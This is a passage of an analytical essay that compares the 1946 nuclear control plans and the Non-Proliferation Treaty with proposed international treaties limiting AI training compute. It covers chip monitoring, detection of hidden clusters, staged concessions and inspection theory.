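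Boudreaux and colleagues make a different criticism in *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND. According to a summary by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They conclude that nobody should expect a country to find an AI proposal fair if it locks in a rival's advantage.

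Proponents of this view contrast the Baruch Plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Asterisk's *The puzzle of non-proliferation* cites a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. He expected many others to follow as costs fell. Serious negotiations on a treaty began in Geneva in 1965.

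Boudreaux and colleagues believe the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in joint restraint.

Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. Stalin also feared inspectors and wanted his own bomb, so fairer terms might have been necessary for an agreement but not sufficient.

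The Non-Proliferation Treaty is itself unequal, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. India has always refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. The treaty worked as well as it did partly because both superpowers were among the five. Its success therefore suggests that an unequal agreement can last if it favours the countries whose consent it needs, which is a narrower lesson than the one Boudreaux and colleagues draw.

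By that standard, an agreement between the United States and China that also restrained everyone else would have a better chance than the American-led forum Altman proposed. India's complaint would also apply to such an agreement. Hatz notes that AI proposals built around a club of advanced countries risk dividing the world in the way critics say the nuclear treaty has.

Supporters of an AI agreement have tried to make it fair. ControlAI wants all signatories to have a stake in setting the pace of the most advanced work, so that existing gaps between countries do not drive an arms race. The AI Futures Project would let companies in several countries reach a similar level. The limits on training in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would apply equally to the United States and China. But people could keep using existing AI services, so the country with the better systems when the treaty took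 effect would keep that advantage.

American policy gives China reason to be suspicious. In November 2026, Business Standard reports, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require American licences for advanced AI chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule was meant to stop China from using American-designed chips abroad. If the United States proposed international limits on AI while keeping such rules, a Chinese diplomat could make nearly the same accusation that Molotov did.

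### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks of its members

The treaty, which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and may keep them. They promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

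The IAEA checks that they keep this promise. It is older than the treaty and grew out of a proposal President Eisenhower made to the United Nations in 1953. Law and Ho describe its mission as both promoting and controlling nuclear technology. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and plants to the agency. Inspectors then compare each country's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. If the figures do not match or a government obstructs the inspectors, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove for atomic violations still applies.

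This system is much less demanding than the one the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed. Under the report's plan, the Authority would have owned Australian uranium from the mine to a Danish reactor. The treaty lets Australia mine and sell its own uranium, and Denmark could buy it and own both the fuel and the reactor. Denmark could even build an enrichment plant, as Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands have done, provided that inspectors could account for the material. The treaty also allows France to keep its nuclear weapons.

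The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the national plants that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had rejected as too close to a bomb programme. It also allows a member to leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it asks less of them than the 1946 plans did. McNamara's list of eight countries gives a rough idea of how well it has worked. China, India and Israel have nuclear weapons, though China tested its first bomb before the treaty existed and the other two never joined. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any. American military protection also gave several of these countries a reason to do without the bomb, so the treaty is only part of the explanation.

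Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about the Baruch Plan, suggests that a partial, targeted agency may be far more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. The nuclear record supports this claim about feasibility. But several countries still got the bomb, and Scher and colleagues think the world might not survive even one such failure with superintelligence.

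### Governments that do not want an agency

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argued for an international AI agency in 2021. By 2025 he had concluded that there was "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate" as the IAEA. His opinion carries some weight because he had favoured the idea and had been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. If governments do not want an agency like the IAEA, they are very unlikely to accept the more powerful authority that the United States proposed in 1946.

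Much of Chesterman's evidence comes from the United Nations. Secretary-General Guterres backed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA in June 2023. But when member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, they did not mention an agency. They asked Guterres to propose an office that would use existing resources to coordinate the UN's own work on AI.

Chesterman also thinks organisations made up of states are badly suited to governing private companies. In March 2024 the General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution, its first on regulating AI. It calls on member states not to use AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights, but only "encourages" the private sector to obey the law. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council in September 2026, but the UN still has no way to impose duties on companies directly.

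The American government has been openly hostile to such a body. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the American think tank NIPP. On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to Business Standard, he then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" or anything that would control and stifle the technology.

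Hürriyet Daily News quotes the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust". If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting all strict rules, including American ones, whereas "globalist" would limit the remark to international rules. On either reading, he would reject an AI version of the Atomic Development Authority.

Other governments are more willing. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi, also in Shenzhen, called for AI to remain under human control. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a plan for global AI governance and a new international body. A year later, China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported that a founding step had been completed. If the United States stays outside, the organisation could end up like the UNAEC's majority plan, which forty countries endorsed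 in 1948 without Soviet consent.

Washington and Beijing have agreed on something much smaller. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence".

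Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that governments change their minds, as the US government did between 1944 and 1946. But that change came after Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe list the mood after a catastrophic war among the circumstances that may not recur. Chesterman's objection is also about what governments will accept. It does not show that an agency would fail if they created one, so it is not a reason to stop designing one.

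### Hatz's defence of the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden, gives the fullest reply to the critics. She studied what scholars use nuclear history for when they write about governing AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers, using terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence". She then added other works from the reference lists of the works she found.

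Hatz considered only works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and arguments for extending existing treaties to military uses of AI. This left 43 works.

Her central finding is that these writers often use nuclear history in ways that do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology closely:

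- It supplies concepts. Theories of deterrence and arms control, for example, help researchers describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War.
- It supplies warnings. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project, found that Soviet spies had penetrated it despite its strict security. He concluded that AI companies should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.
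- It widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss. Because serious people proposed an international monopoly in 1946, Emery-Xu and colleagues could revive the idea for AI without seeming absurd.

Hatz is right that critics cannot dismiss a precedent merely by listing differences. For example, the rule that an unauthorised act is itself a violation can apply to a training run, even though a training run is very different from a uranium mine. Studying the differences can also help negotiators find out in advance whether a method that worked for reactors would fail for software.

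The warnings are less reliable than the concepts because they depend on knowing why a plan failed. If unfairness was only one of several causes, as Zaidi and Dafoe think, a negotiator who followed Boudreaux and colleagues and corrected only the unfairness might repeat the failure. Hatz acknowledges part of this difficulty, citing Ord's point that we cannot directly observe what would have happened had history gone differently.

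The selection of the 43 works also favors the analogy. Hatz left out writers who discussed it without drawing lessons from a nuclear case, so those she included had already found the history worth using. Her review shows how they used it but does not test whether their advice was good.

She concedes much to the critics. Most of the studies she reviewed on an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of that approach, and many researchers think copying any single institution would be inappropriate. She accepts that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. She therefore defends studying the 1946 plans but not using them as a blueprint.

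Hatz also does not answer the complaint by commentators in AI Frontiers that time spent on an "IAEA for AI" is taken from more practical work on standards. Widening the range of options is useful only if some of the added options are worth pursuing, and she does not try to show that an international monopoly is one of them. She does find that early studies often dealt with the 1940s, while more recent ones frequently turn to the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control.

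## Whether control of one scarce input can hold: uranium then, computer chips now

The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report could treat any unauthorised uranium mine as a violation because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, rich ore seemed to occur in few places, and a whole bomb programme looked too big to hide. An AI treaty with the same rule would need an input with similar properties, and the usual candidate is the advanced computer chip. The eighty years of nuclear history since then show how well the report's assumptions about uranium lasted.

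### What became of denaturing

Twelve Manhattan Project scientists wrote in a State Department statement of 9 April 1946, reproduced by Atomic Archive, that denaturing "cannot of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare". They included Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium; Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos; and Manson Benedict, who had headed a division of the company that designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. The scientists still thought denaturing would probably help as one part of the report's system, but said that nobody could estimate its value precisely without more experience of peacetime atomic energy.

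Something like denaturing did work for uranium. Most power reactors today burn uranium with only a few per cent of uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb from that without enriching it further. This protection therefore depends on control of enrichment plants, as the twelve scientists had warned.

The idea largely failed for plutonium. In the mid-1990s, the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* concluded that "virtually any combination" of plutonium isotopes could make a nuclear weapon, though some were less convenient or efficient than others. The Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) repeats this in almost identical words, so the two should probably count as one judgement that the government adopted.

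The physicist Alexander DeVolpi calls the concern about plutonium from power reactors "unjustified and prolonged" and traces much of it to a 1962 American test about which the government has released little. He suspects that the plutonium in that test was better suited to weapons than what power stations ordinarily produce. If he is right, the test is weaker evidence than officials have implied. But the Authority would have had to assume he was right when it leased out fuel, and if he was wrong, every licensed operator would have had bomb material.

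The failure of denaturing matters because the consultants called an activity safe only if it could not contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators intended. The National Academy of Sciences noted that virtually all operating reactors produce plutonium. Since denaturing does not make that plutonium safe, nearly every modern power reactor would be dangerous by the consultants' test, and the Authority would have had to run it.

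### How scarce uranium turned out to be

Barnard and colleagues, the consultants for the Acheson–Lilienthal report, wrote that uranium and thorium were distributed "with relative abundance throughout the world" and that prospectors would clearly find more. They claimed only that high concentrations were rare, and they wanted the Authority to study ways of recovering uranium from materials that contained little of it. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) says that people in 1946 thought uranium was extremely scarce and therefore expected mining to be easy to control, but this describes General Groves better than the consultants.

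Groves tried to buy up the uranium supply. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes a secret survey in which his staff went through tens of thousands of documents and gathered information on more than fifty countries. To avoid questions from Congress, the Manhattan Project put tens of millions of dollars for the survey and the ore into Groves's personal bank account. In 1945 the Anglo-American trust persuaded Belgium to grant it exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo.

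His claim that the trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of uranium output covered only countries already producing it. His letter making the claim, which the Department of State later published, also showed that the trust's share fell quickly as the ore got poorer. The British Empire held 60 per cent of the large, lower-grade deposits that mining companies could develop soon, and Sweden held the rest. The trust's countries held only 35 per cent of the poorest large deposits, which might be developed after ten years or more if cost did not matter, while the Soviet Union and Argentina held the other 65 per cent.

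Groves expected Soviet ore to stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but Stalin was willing to pay. The Soviet programme got most of its first ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia while engineers opened up remote deposits at home. By 1948, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it had enough ore for industrial-scale enrichment.

Later exploration found far more. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* puts the world's identified recoverable uranium at 7,934,500 tonnes at the start of 2023. Groves had treated 100 tons of uranium and thorium as the smallest practical working stock for an atomic project. The 2023 total equals about 80,000 such stocks, though the comparison is loose because most of that uranium is still in the ground.

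The consultants were right that uranium was necessary. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Uranium 2024* (2025) confirms that no form of nuclear fission power is possible without it.

### What this does to the warning time

Warning time starts only when somebody notices the breach. The Soviet programme began in earnest in August 1945 and produced a test explosion four years later. Other governments would have had about three years' notice if foreign geologists had spotted new Soviet mines in 1946, and about one year if they had noticed them only in 1948, when the ore supply became sufficient. In fact they had no notice, and the historian Vince Houghton writes that the discovery of the test in September 1949 shocked the American intelligence establishment.

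The Soviet case was not a fair test of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, because Stalin refused to admit the Authority's geologists. The consultants had argued that a whole bomb effort "should be impossible to hide" from an organisation with a permanent right to survey any region. Warning of such an effort therefore depended heavily on that right. Abundant uranium would have made the geologists' job harder by giving them more places to watch.

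The report's estimate that a country would need a year or more to make enough bombs after seizing one of the Authority's plants holds up better. It depended on small stocks and on how long the bombs would take to make, not on how much uranium was in the ground. The estimate of two or three years for diverting fuel from a licensed power reactor looks too long, at least for plutonium, because part of that time was for removing the denaturant.

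International ownership of enrichment plants and plutonium reactors could have survived all this, since the case for it did not depend on uranium being scarce. Owning the mines would have been much harder, because the Authority would have had to buy or lease deposits in many more countries. By December 1946, the majority in the UNAEC had already given up on owning ore in the ground. Because it would also have had to run nearly all power reactors, the Authority would have become the near-monopoly that the consultants had hoped to avoid.

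Enrichment also became easier to hide. Barnard and colleagues observed that the plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power. They thought this would probably always be true, but that it was "not a law of nature". Engineers later developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium in smaller buildings with far less electricity.

### Why chips are the usual candidate

Training an AI system takes data, methods and large numbers of specialised chips. Anyone can copy data and methods, but chips are physical objects that are expensive and difficult to make, and the most advanced systems need thousands of them. Many proposals for AI treaties therefore limit "compute", the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

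Few companies can make these chips. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that Taiwan produced most of the world's AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC was the leading manufacturer. At that time, the Dutch company ASML alone supplied the machines that print the finest circuits, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

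Taiwan's political status complicates this, because China claims the island and few countries recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect the plants under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

The history of uranium is a reason for caution about market shares. Groves's 97 per cent measured what countries were producing in 1945, but was a poor guide to what a determined government could produce at any price. Taiwan's share of AI chips has the same weakness. China already has large AI machines built with Chinese-designed chips, such as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which the drafters list among the systems that owners would have to declare. American export controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

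Chips also work for years after they are sold, whereas the Authority's licensees would have had to keep replacing their reactor fuel. An agreement that controlled only new production would therefore miss all the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues answer that newer chips will soon outnumber the old ones, but the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

### How inspectors would check

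Their draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above the size limit and move it into a declared facility. Governments would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could falsely report a chip as broken and use it elsewhere.

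Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, is easy to find from its size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. For small sites they would use sales records, interviews with technicians, police work and whistleblowers, but these methods work well only if the government wants to find the chips. If a government is hiding its own chips, Scher and colleagues would rely on foreign intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites.

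Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing, especially whether they were training a new system or running an old one. Scher and colleagues believe that, for now, this requires people with continuing physical access to the machines. Chips might eventually report on their own use. In a 2024 study cited by Scher and colleagues, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that mechanisms able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready in months. By November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they counted the two to five years from that date instead. Manufacturers would need more time to build the mechanisms into new chips or fit them to old ones.

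The consultants of 1946 feared that inspectors would miss a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. The drafters address this problem with a list of approved training methods for medium-sized runs. An inspector who found an unfamiliar method would not have to understand it, because its presence would be evidence of forbidden research. This applies the consultants' rule about mines to training methods, but it covers only training that inspectors can see.

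### How long an undeclared cluster would take

The draft treaty's limits are 16 H100s for an undeclared cluster and 10²⁴ operations for a training run. The time a cluster at the size limit would need to reach the training limit depends on several assumptions:

- One H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on numbers stored in 16 bits.
- The operator stores numbers in 8 bits instead, which doubles the speed. Each of these faster operations counts in full towards the limit.
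- The chips achieve half their theoretical speed, a figure known as 50 per cent utilisation.
- They run day and night, without breakdowns or failed attempts, and have enough memory for the job.

The cluster's speed is then 16 × 989 × 10¹² × 2 × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁴ operations would take 63 million seconds, or two years. Scher and colleagues reach the same answer and call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The run would take three years and four months at 30 per cent utilisation, and four years with 16-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation.

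Now suppose that researchers find methods that need only a tenth of the operations to build an equally capable system. A system that used to take 10²⁴ operations, or two years on a 16-chip cluster, would then take 10²³ operations, or 73 days on the same chips. To restore the two-year delay, governments would have to lower the size limit from 16 chips to between one and two, which would mean policing individual workstations.

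The drafters cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability have fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 25 months. A single invention can also bring much of that reduction at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of seven.

The training the limit permits would also become more dangerous if the trend continued. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about three times the limit of 10²⁴ operations. If training efficiency tripled each year, a developer could have matched the model a year later without exceeding the limit.

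The two-year figure does not cover a quicker route, which is to further train one of the many powerful models that are already free to download. The draft treaty would limit such training to 10²³ operations, but an undeclared cluster of 16 chips could pass that limit in 73 days with present methods. If the methods became ten times more efficient, the cluster could do the equivalent work in about a week.

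The calculation also assumes that someone who breaks the training limit will respect the size limit, which seems unlikely. The table applies the same assumptions to larger hidden clusters.

| Size of cluster in H100s | How hard it is to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time for an equally capable system with methods ten times more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
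| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years | 73 days |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 117 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably within reach of intelligence services | 28 hours | 3 hours |

At 2025 prices, 100 of these chips cost about $3 million, which many companies and any government could afford. Very large clusters usually run somewhat less efficiently than small ones, so the shorter times are probably too low. Even so, a cluster that inspectors would struggle to find could reach the limit in about four months.

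Declared data centres would give even less warning. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could reach the training limit in under three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in twelve days. The consultants of 1946 had hoped for a year or more of warning after the seizure of an atomic plant. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed the existing chips and dismantled the industry that makes them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they hope that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the agreement will make up for the shorter warning.

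These times are not directly comparable to the time needed to make a bomb. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and the drafters deliberately set their limit below the level they expected to be dangerous. A violator would probably also need many experiments before a successful run.

### How the two inputs compare

| | Uranium | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Rich ore seemed rare in 1946, but prospectors later found plenty | Few factories can make them, but owners already hold large stocks |
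| Visibility | Mines and plants are large, yet Western intelligence missed the scale of Soviet mining | Large data centres are conspicuous; clusters below 100 chips are not |
| Civil use | Slight in 1946 | Widespread, and the same chips can train new systems and run old ones |
| Substitutes | None for fission; thorium needs uranium to start it | Weaker chips in larger numbers, or better methods that need fewer chips |
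| Copying the product | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with the files can copy a trained system, but needs chips to run it |

Chips have one advantage over uranium, because they come from a few factories that inspectors could watch. But they are easier to do without. The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied on physical facts that its consultants did not expect new discoveries to overturn, and uranium is still necessary for fission eighty years later. Researchers keep improving the methods that determine how many chips a given AI system requires.

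AI models can be copied, which makes each failure of control harder to repair. A government that stole plutonium would have had to steal more for its next bombs, whereas a developer who completed one forbidden training run could send copies of the model anywhere. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already trained above the proposed limit by mid-2025. Many are openly available, and the drafters accept that no treaty could stop people from using them. If one of these models proved dangerous in itself, governments would have to control how AI is run as well as how it is trained, and they would have to monitor far more computers.

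Governments could test some of these points before signing an agreement. A willing country could hide clusters of 100 and 1,000 chips and invite foreign inspectors to look for them. If the inspectors usually failed to find the 1,000-chip clusters, the size limit would offer little protection, because a cluster that size could reach the training limit in twelve days. To test the monitoring of data centres, operators in a monitored centre could try to disguise a training run as ordinary service to customers. Chip makers could compare their production records with the chips inspectors can locate. The accounts would have to be very accurate, because a thousand missing chips would matter.

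The rate of improvement in training methods is harder to test and probably more important. Researchers would need to find out whether it continues when they have only small clusters. If progress depends on large experiments, limiting chips would slow it too, and the limits could remain effective for many years. If researchers can keep up a threefold annual gain on a few chips, a single H100 will be able to do what now takes sixteen in about two and a half years.

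## Who gives up what first, and what enforces the agreement

Even if inspectors could find every uranium mine or every large cluster of chips, governments would still have to carry out an agreement in steps. At some point, one government would have given up more than it had received, and the other could stop there and keep the advantage. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed an order of steps that would have put the other at this disadvantage.

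### A model with four steps

Suppose that the United States and the Soviet Union want an agreement with four steps. The United States discloses its atomic knowledge, hands its plants to an international authority and gives up its bombs, while the Soviet Union admits inspectors. A real treaty would have bound both sides to every step, but in this model each step falls to the side with more to lose by it. The Soviet Union had no bombs in 1946, and its first reactor started up only that Christmas, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?* by Bertrand Goldschmidt, scientific adviser to the French delegation at the UNAEC.

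The payoffs are invented. They measure how much better or worse off each side would be if the agreement collapsed at a given stage than if it had never begun. The United States loses 1 point from disclosure, 2 from handing over the plants and 3 from giving up the bombs. The loss from disclosure is small because, as the American consultants pointed out in a chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, it would leave every bomb and plant where it was. The Soviet Union loses 6 points from admitting inspectors, because they would learn where its mines and factories were. Each loss is an equal gain for the other side. If both sides complete all four steps, these gains and losses cancel out, and each side gains 2 points for escaping an arms race.

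| Collapse after | American order | US score | Soviet score | Soviet order | US score | Soviet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | US discloses knowledge | −1 | +1 | US gives up bombs | −3 | +3 |
| Step 2 | Soviet Union admits inspectors | +5 | −5 | US discloses knowledge | −4 | +4 |
| Step 3 | US hands over plants | +3 | −3 | US hands over plants | −6 | +6 |
| No collapse | US gives up bombs | +2 | +2 | Soviet Union admits inspectors | +2 | +2 |

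Under the American order, the United States never falls below −1, while the Soviet Union falls to −5 as soon as the inspectors arrive. At that point the United States would score 5 by stopping and only 2 by finishing, so it would do better to stop and keep both its bombs and what it had learned about Soviet industry. Soviet leaders could worry about this even if they thought Truman honest, because a later Congress might have preferred to stop. Wallace's complaint about the Soviet Union's two cards concerned the same danger.

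The Soviet order reverses the positions. The United States falls to −6 before any inspector enters the Soviet Union, which could then keep its 6 points by refusing to admit them. (Gromyko never agreed to hand plants to an international owner. The model keeps that step only so that the two orders contain the same concessions.)

The scores also show how much trust each order requires. Suppose a state fears a collapse only at its own worst point and believes the agreement will succeed with probability *p*. Under the American order, the Soviet Union should sign only if 2*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 71 per cent. Under the Soviet order, the United States would need *p* to be above 75 per cent. Few people in either capital had that much confidence in the other side.

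If the concessions are divided into six equal rounds, then in each round the Soviet Union opens up one point's worth of territory, and the United States gives up one point's worth of knowledge, plants or bombs. A side that has to go first falls only 1 point behind, so the risk is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than one in three. The side that is ahead would get 1 point by stopping and 2 by finishing, so it has a reason to continue. With *n* rounds, it would get 6/*n* points by stopping, which is less than the 2 points for finishing only if there are more than three rounds.

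Different numbers would change these thresholds, but each side would still prefer the other to make its largest concession first. Matched steps also work only if both sides value the finished agreement, so no number of rounds would have been enough if Stalin placed no value on escaping an arms race.

Staged exchanges also require concessions that governments can make a little at a time. The United States could easily have given up its bombs in stages. Goldschmidt puts the stock at about half a dozen in mid-1946 and two dozen by mid-1948, and thinks it was too small for the government to have hidden a significant number. But the first step would have been to tell Moscow how few bombs there were. Soviet secrecy was harder to give up in stages, because the Americans could not unlearn the location of a factory. The Soviet Union could have opened its least sensitive regions first, but inspectors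 had the least reason to look there.

When the Soviet Union offered its own inspection scheme in June 1947, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in France that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The Soviet delegate still wanted the ban on bombs to take effect before the control treaty. In 1948 his government dropped that condition and proposed that both treaties take effect together. This came closer to having the two sides act in step, but their tasks would have taken different amounts of time. The United States could have dismantled its bombs in three months, as Gromyko had originally proposed, while a geological survey of the Soviet Union would have taken years. A workable schedule would have had to follow the work each side had completed rather than the dates the treaties took effect.

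### How inspection can make an attack easier

The model's result depends mostly on the 6-point loss from admitting inspectors, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a theory of why that loss might be so large. It considers one state that might arm in secret and another that wants to check. Inspection has to be thorough enough for the checking state to catch a violation in time, but it must not reveal so much that the checking state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two states cannot make a deal that depends on inspectors.

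For example, suppose that the United States needed a 70 per cent chance of detecting a Soviet bomb programme, but that any inspection with more than a 40 per cent chance would also reveal enough targets to make an attack attractive. No compromise between 40 and 70 would satisfy either side. (These figures are invented too.)

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by adding inspectors until cheating became unprofitable. On this account, the information that honest states would reveal under inspection is a greater obstacle to arms control than the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for its scarcity.

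The Soviet case in 1946 fits the theory closely. American intelligence knew too little about Soviet sites to verify an agreement without inspectors, but inspectors with wide access would also have found the targets that American planners lacked. The Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky objected in the General Assembly in 1948 that the majority plan would give United Nations inspectors, and through them American commanders, "a complete map of military objectives".

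An international staff might have solved the problem if it had told each government only whether the other was complying. The Atomic Development Authority could have done this, but the Soviet physicist Skobeltsyn expected it to be American in practice. Later events in Iraq suggest that his suspicion was reasonable. After the Gulf War of 1991, the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service even though, by 1996, he had no banned weapons programmes left to hide.

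The United States also had secrets to protect. It had few atomic bombs in 1946, and an accurate count would have weakened the threat it relied on while it demobilized its army. The British Admiralty had opposed inspections in the early 1930s for a similar reason. Inspections would have revealed what the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how far the Admiralty's stocks of war material had dwindled.

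Coe and Vaynman's work also supports the consultants' decision to apply controls early in the production of a bomb. Fissile material comes from a few large plants, while a government could assemble weapons at any of its military bases. A ban on producing the material therefore needs less intrusive inspection than a ban on assembling weapons. The consultants lost part of this advantage because their plan also needed geologists who could go anywhere to look for uranium.

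Better inspection methods can sometimes remove the difficulty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. Its negotiators later suggested constant checks at a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether each missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspection, and the two countries signed the treaty in 1987. Nobody had such a method for uranium in 1946, and a factory sensor would not have detected a mine that inspectors didn't know about.

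### What a rule against vetoes could add

Even after both sides had completed every step, one of them could have seized the plants on its soil. Baruch wanted to deny the violator a veto in the Security Council, while Walter Lippmann thought the only remedy would be war, which no veto could prevent.

The rule against vetoing punishment would have been most useful against a small country with a powerful friend. Without it, the Soviet Union could have blocked action against Poland, for example, and the United States could have protected its own allies in the same way. Against a great power, the rule could only have made war more likely or better organised. A lawful decision might have persuaded hesitant allies to join in, and governments that had promised in advance not to block punishment would have had one less excuse for not acting.

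How much this mattered depends on how close the violator already was to being deterred. If a violator gains 6 points when nobody responds and loses 20 when the others go to war (again, invented figures), it gains on average by cheating as long as the chance of war is below 23 per cent. A rule that raised the chance from 20 to 30 per cent would therefore deter it, but one that raised the chance from 2 to 5 per cent, or from 60 to 70, would not change its decision.

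John Hancock, Baruch's adviser, worried most about American reluctance to punish violations, and later experience gives his worry some support. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. A Soviet or Russian veto could not stop the United States from withdrawing from a treaty or rearming, so the reluctance must have had other causes, which a rule against vetoes would not have removed. The rule probably offered the United States a small gain in deterrence, but it gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse the whole plan.

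### Calls for an ultimatum or a preventive war

If war was the final sanction, the United States could also threaten war to get an agreement. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made this argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946. He wanted the West to press the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war, because he was fairly sure the Soviets would give way. He returned to the idea several times up to 1948, later denied that he had ever favoured preventive war, and then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had.

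Some officers wanted to use force without first issuing an ultimatum. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat.

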